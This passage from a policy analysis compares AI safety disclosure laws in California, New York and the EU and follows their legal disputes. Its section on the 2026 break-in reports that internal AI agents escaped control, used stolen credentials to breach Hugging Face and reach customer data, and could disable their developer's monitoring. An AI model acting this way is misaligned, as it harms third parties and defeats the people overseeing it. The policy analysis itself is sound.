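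Developers can show they comply by signing a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, and its signatories must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. As in California, they decide for themselves what level of each risk is acceptable, but they must send their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office in a report on each model. They must usually also have outsiders evaluate the model.

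More than 20 companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts of the AI Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer had signed.

Refusing to sign does not exempt Meta from the Act. The Commission says in its guidelines that it expects non-signatories to show that their own measures are adequate, for example by comparing them with the code point by point, and that they may receive more requests for information. xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright. This resembles the British comply-or-explain model, except that a regulator with the power to fine judges the explanation. The explanation also goes to the regulator, not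 the public, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether Meta's alternative is better or worse than the code.

| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act as amended, New York | AI Act, EU (most capable models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties require revenue above $500 million | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operated in New York | Providers of models on the EU market, presumed above 10^25 operations |
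| Answers that comply | Any framework that covers ten topics and that the developer follows | The same, "in detail" | Follow the code, or show other adequate measures |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Cost of silence | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; no right to operate without registering | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
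| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues | The Commission's AI Office |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |

For a developer with $10 billion in yearly sales, a maximum fine in California is $1 million, while the EU could fine it $300 million.

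### The break-in that triggered no report

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, described earlier, was the first serious test of these laws. Models that OpenAI was testing internally got in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's later complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

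OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in itself, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. SB 53 had not required any of these announcements, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The state also concluded that the break-in did not meet its reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This conclusion follows from the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident.

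| What developers must report | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and a person is injured or killed | No reported injuries |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control over a model injures or kills someone | OpenAI lost control, but without reported injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable, since the models got past OpenAI's controls during a test of hacking, not of deception |

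SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack by an unsupervised model, but only at a scale that makes reporting almost redundant, since an attack that causes $1 billion of damage will be in the news. Near misses are more useful for prevention, as the anonymous reports of American pilots show, but SB 53 covers few of them. New York copied the four definitions, so its 72-hour reporting deadline would not have started either.

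In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI proposed that developers monitor these models for behavior that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but possibly not an agent that disables its developer's own monitoring without breaching anyone else's systems.

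In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under public nuisance law and the state's general law against unfair business practices, which carries penalties of $2,500 per violation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

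The suit shows how a published position can matter after a disaster. Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, which he could not do if OpenAI had made none. But he also cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer might conclude that publishing less is safer. American companies had the same worry about their year-2000 repairs, and Congress responded by limiting the use of their readiness statements in court. SB 53 has no comparable protection beyond its exception for good faith.

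In October the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the break-ins, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission might argue that the developers failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly.

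### How good the published frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice from these frameworks on each criterion would have scored 52 percent.

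Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, a capability level at which development would stop, and a systematic search for unknown risks. Without numbers, it is hard to hold a company to its framework. Outsiders can demand the calculation behind a promise to keep the yearly chance of a disaster below one in a million, but not behind a promise to keep the risk "acceptable".

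The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, also counts conduct such as testing and information sharing. In its December 2025 index it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies a D or lower. Both assessments reflect their makers' views of good practice. A company's protections can also be better or worse than its documents suggest.

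These scores are a baseline because they were assigned before SB 53 took effect. Assessors could score the companies again in 2027 and use those that the law does not require to publish as a rough comparison, although most of these are much smaller or based in China.

### What has changed since companies began to publish

The clearest case of a safety framework changing a model's release came before any law required companies to have such a framework. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Its voluntary framework required stricter safeguards in that case, so Anthropic released the model with additional filters and security. About a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to exclude sophisticated insiders.

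Other changes also weakened commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It argued that one developer pausing while others continued would not make the world safer. The OpenAI change came before SB 53 became law, so the law cannot have caused it. The Anthropic change came seven weeks after the law took effect. The legal duty to follow its own promises is a plausible reason for Anthropic to make fewer of them, and so is competition, the reason it gave.

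Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older policy as a voluntary one. A company with two documents can make cautious promises in the one the state enforces and ambitious ones in the other, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. Disputes over insurance policies that are silent on a risk also involve unclear wording, but courts interpret unclear insurance clauses against the company that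 wrote them. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks.

Some changes resulted more from the break-in than from any law. Constantin reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules because of the break-in. Similarly, Californians bolted down their houses after earthquakes, not after being offered insurance.

Some evidence suggests that companies keep products out of Europe, but it does not show that the AI Act is the reason. In July 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models would not apply for another year, and the dispute was mainly about whether Meta could train on Europeans' personal data.

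An easier way to avoid publishing a report is to keep the model inside the company. California requires a developer to publish a report when it makes a model available to others, except when it gives access mainly for development or testing. While only staff use the model, the public receives no report and the state receives only a summary. No published evidence shows that a developer has delayed a release for this reason. But the models that broke into Hugging Face were internal, so public reports would not have covered the most dangerous episode so far even if every developer had fully complied.

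### The constitutional limit on compelled positions

American law restricts how far a government can force companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the social media company X challenged a California law, AB 587, that made large platforms report twice a year on how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. A platform could comply by reporting that it had no policy on one of these subjects, so the law came very close to requiring only that companies state a position.

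Courts often accept rules that make a seller publish "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its products, such as a warning label. The trial judge applied this lenient standard, but the federal appeals court for the western states disagreed because the reports did not advertise or sell anything and made a company express views on disputed political categories in the state's terms. The appeals court applied the strictest standard, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means, and found that the reporting provisions would probably fail. California could instead have made platforms disclose whether they moderated certain categories of speech, without having to define them, or publish a sample of removed posts. In a settlement in February 2025, California agreed not to enforce the reporting provisions.

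The ruling against the conflict minerals label, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. A government may usually require a company to report facts, but it has a weaker legal case when it requires the company to judge itself or give an opinion on a contested question.

SB 53 is easier to defend in court than AB 587. It concerns what a company does with its own product, and the harms it names, such as mass deaths, are not politically divisive. The state can also argue that reports on a dangerous product are closer to a pharmaceutical company's safety data than to an opinion about extremism. But a developer that regards loss of control as science fiction must still publish how it assesses that risk, using the state's definition, and could argue that this forces it to endorse the state's view. California lets companies write their own thresholds, which makes the frameworks vague but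 lowers compliance costs and makes the law more likely to survive such a challenge.

A law that required AI companies to publish their stance on misinformation or political bias in chatbots would be much closer to AB 587. A law that required a yes or no answer to "Is your model safe?" would have the same problem as the conflict minerals label. *X Corp.* is unlikely to threaten a rule that makes insurers affirm or exclude coverage for AI losses, because that rule governs contract terms, which states have long regulated.

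Companies have also objected on property-rights grounds. In December 2025, xAI sued to block another California law, which requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. SB 53 partly avoids this objection by letting companies redact trade secrets if they describe the kind of information removed and keep the full text for five years.

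### Federal override and the next round of bills

Congress could replace the state laws with a single federal rule, and has repeatedly considered blocking them without passing one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Later that year supporters of the ban tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed it (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and it did not pass. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A year later the state laws remained in place, and White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, described Congress as seemingly unable to compromise.

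Supporters of federal action disagree about whether SB 53 is a good model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the government would have no emergency powers to stop an imminent catastrophe, even if it learned of one from a company's report. The objection matters most if a federal law also overrides state laws, because states then couldn't add such powers themselves.

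California is already moving beyond disclosure. Bills introduced on 7 December 2026 include AB 1 and SB 27. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, reviewing the text in *RTFB* (2026), expects AB 1 to strengthen SB 53. SB 27 would limit the computing power that developers may use for AI research and require minimum spending on safety. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a plan to station independent auditors inside the leading companies. Germany legislated on executives' pay because companies declined to follow its code, whereas the California bills came after break-ins that happened even though the companies had published their frameworks.
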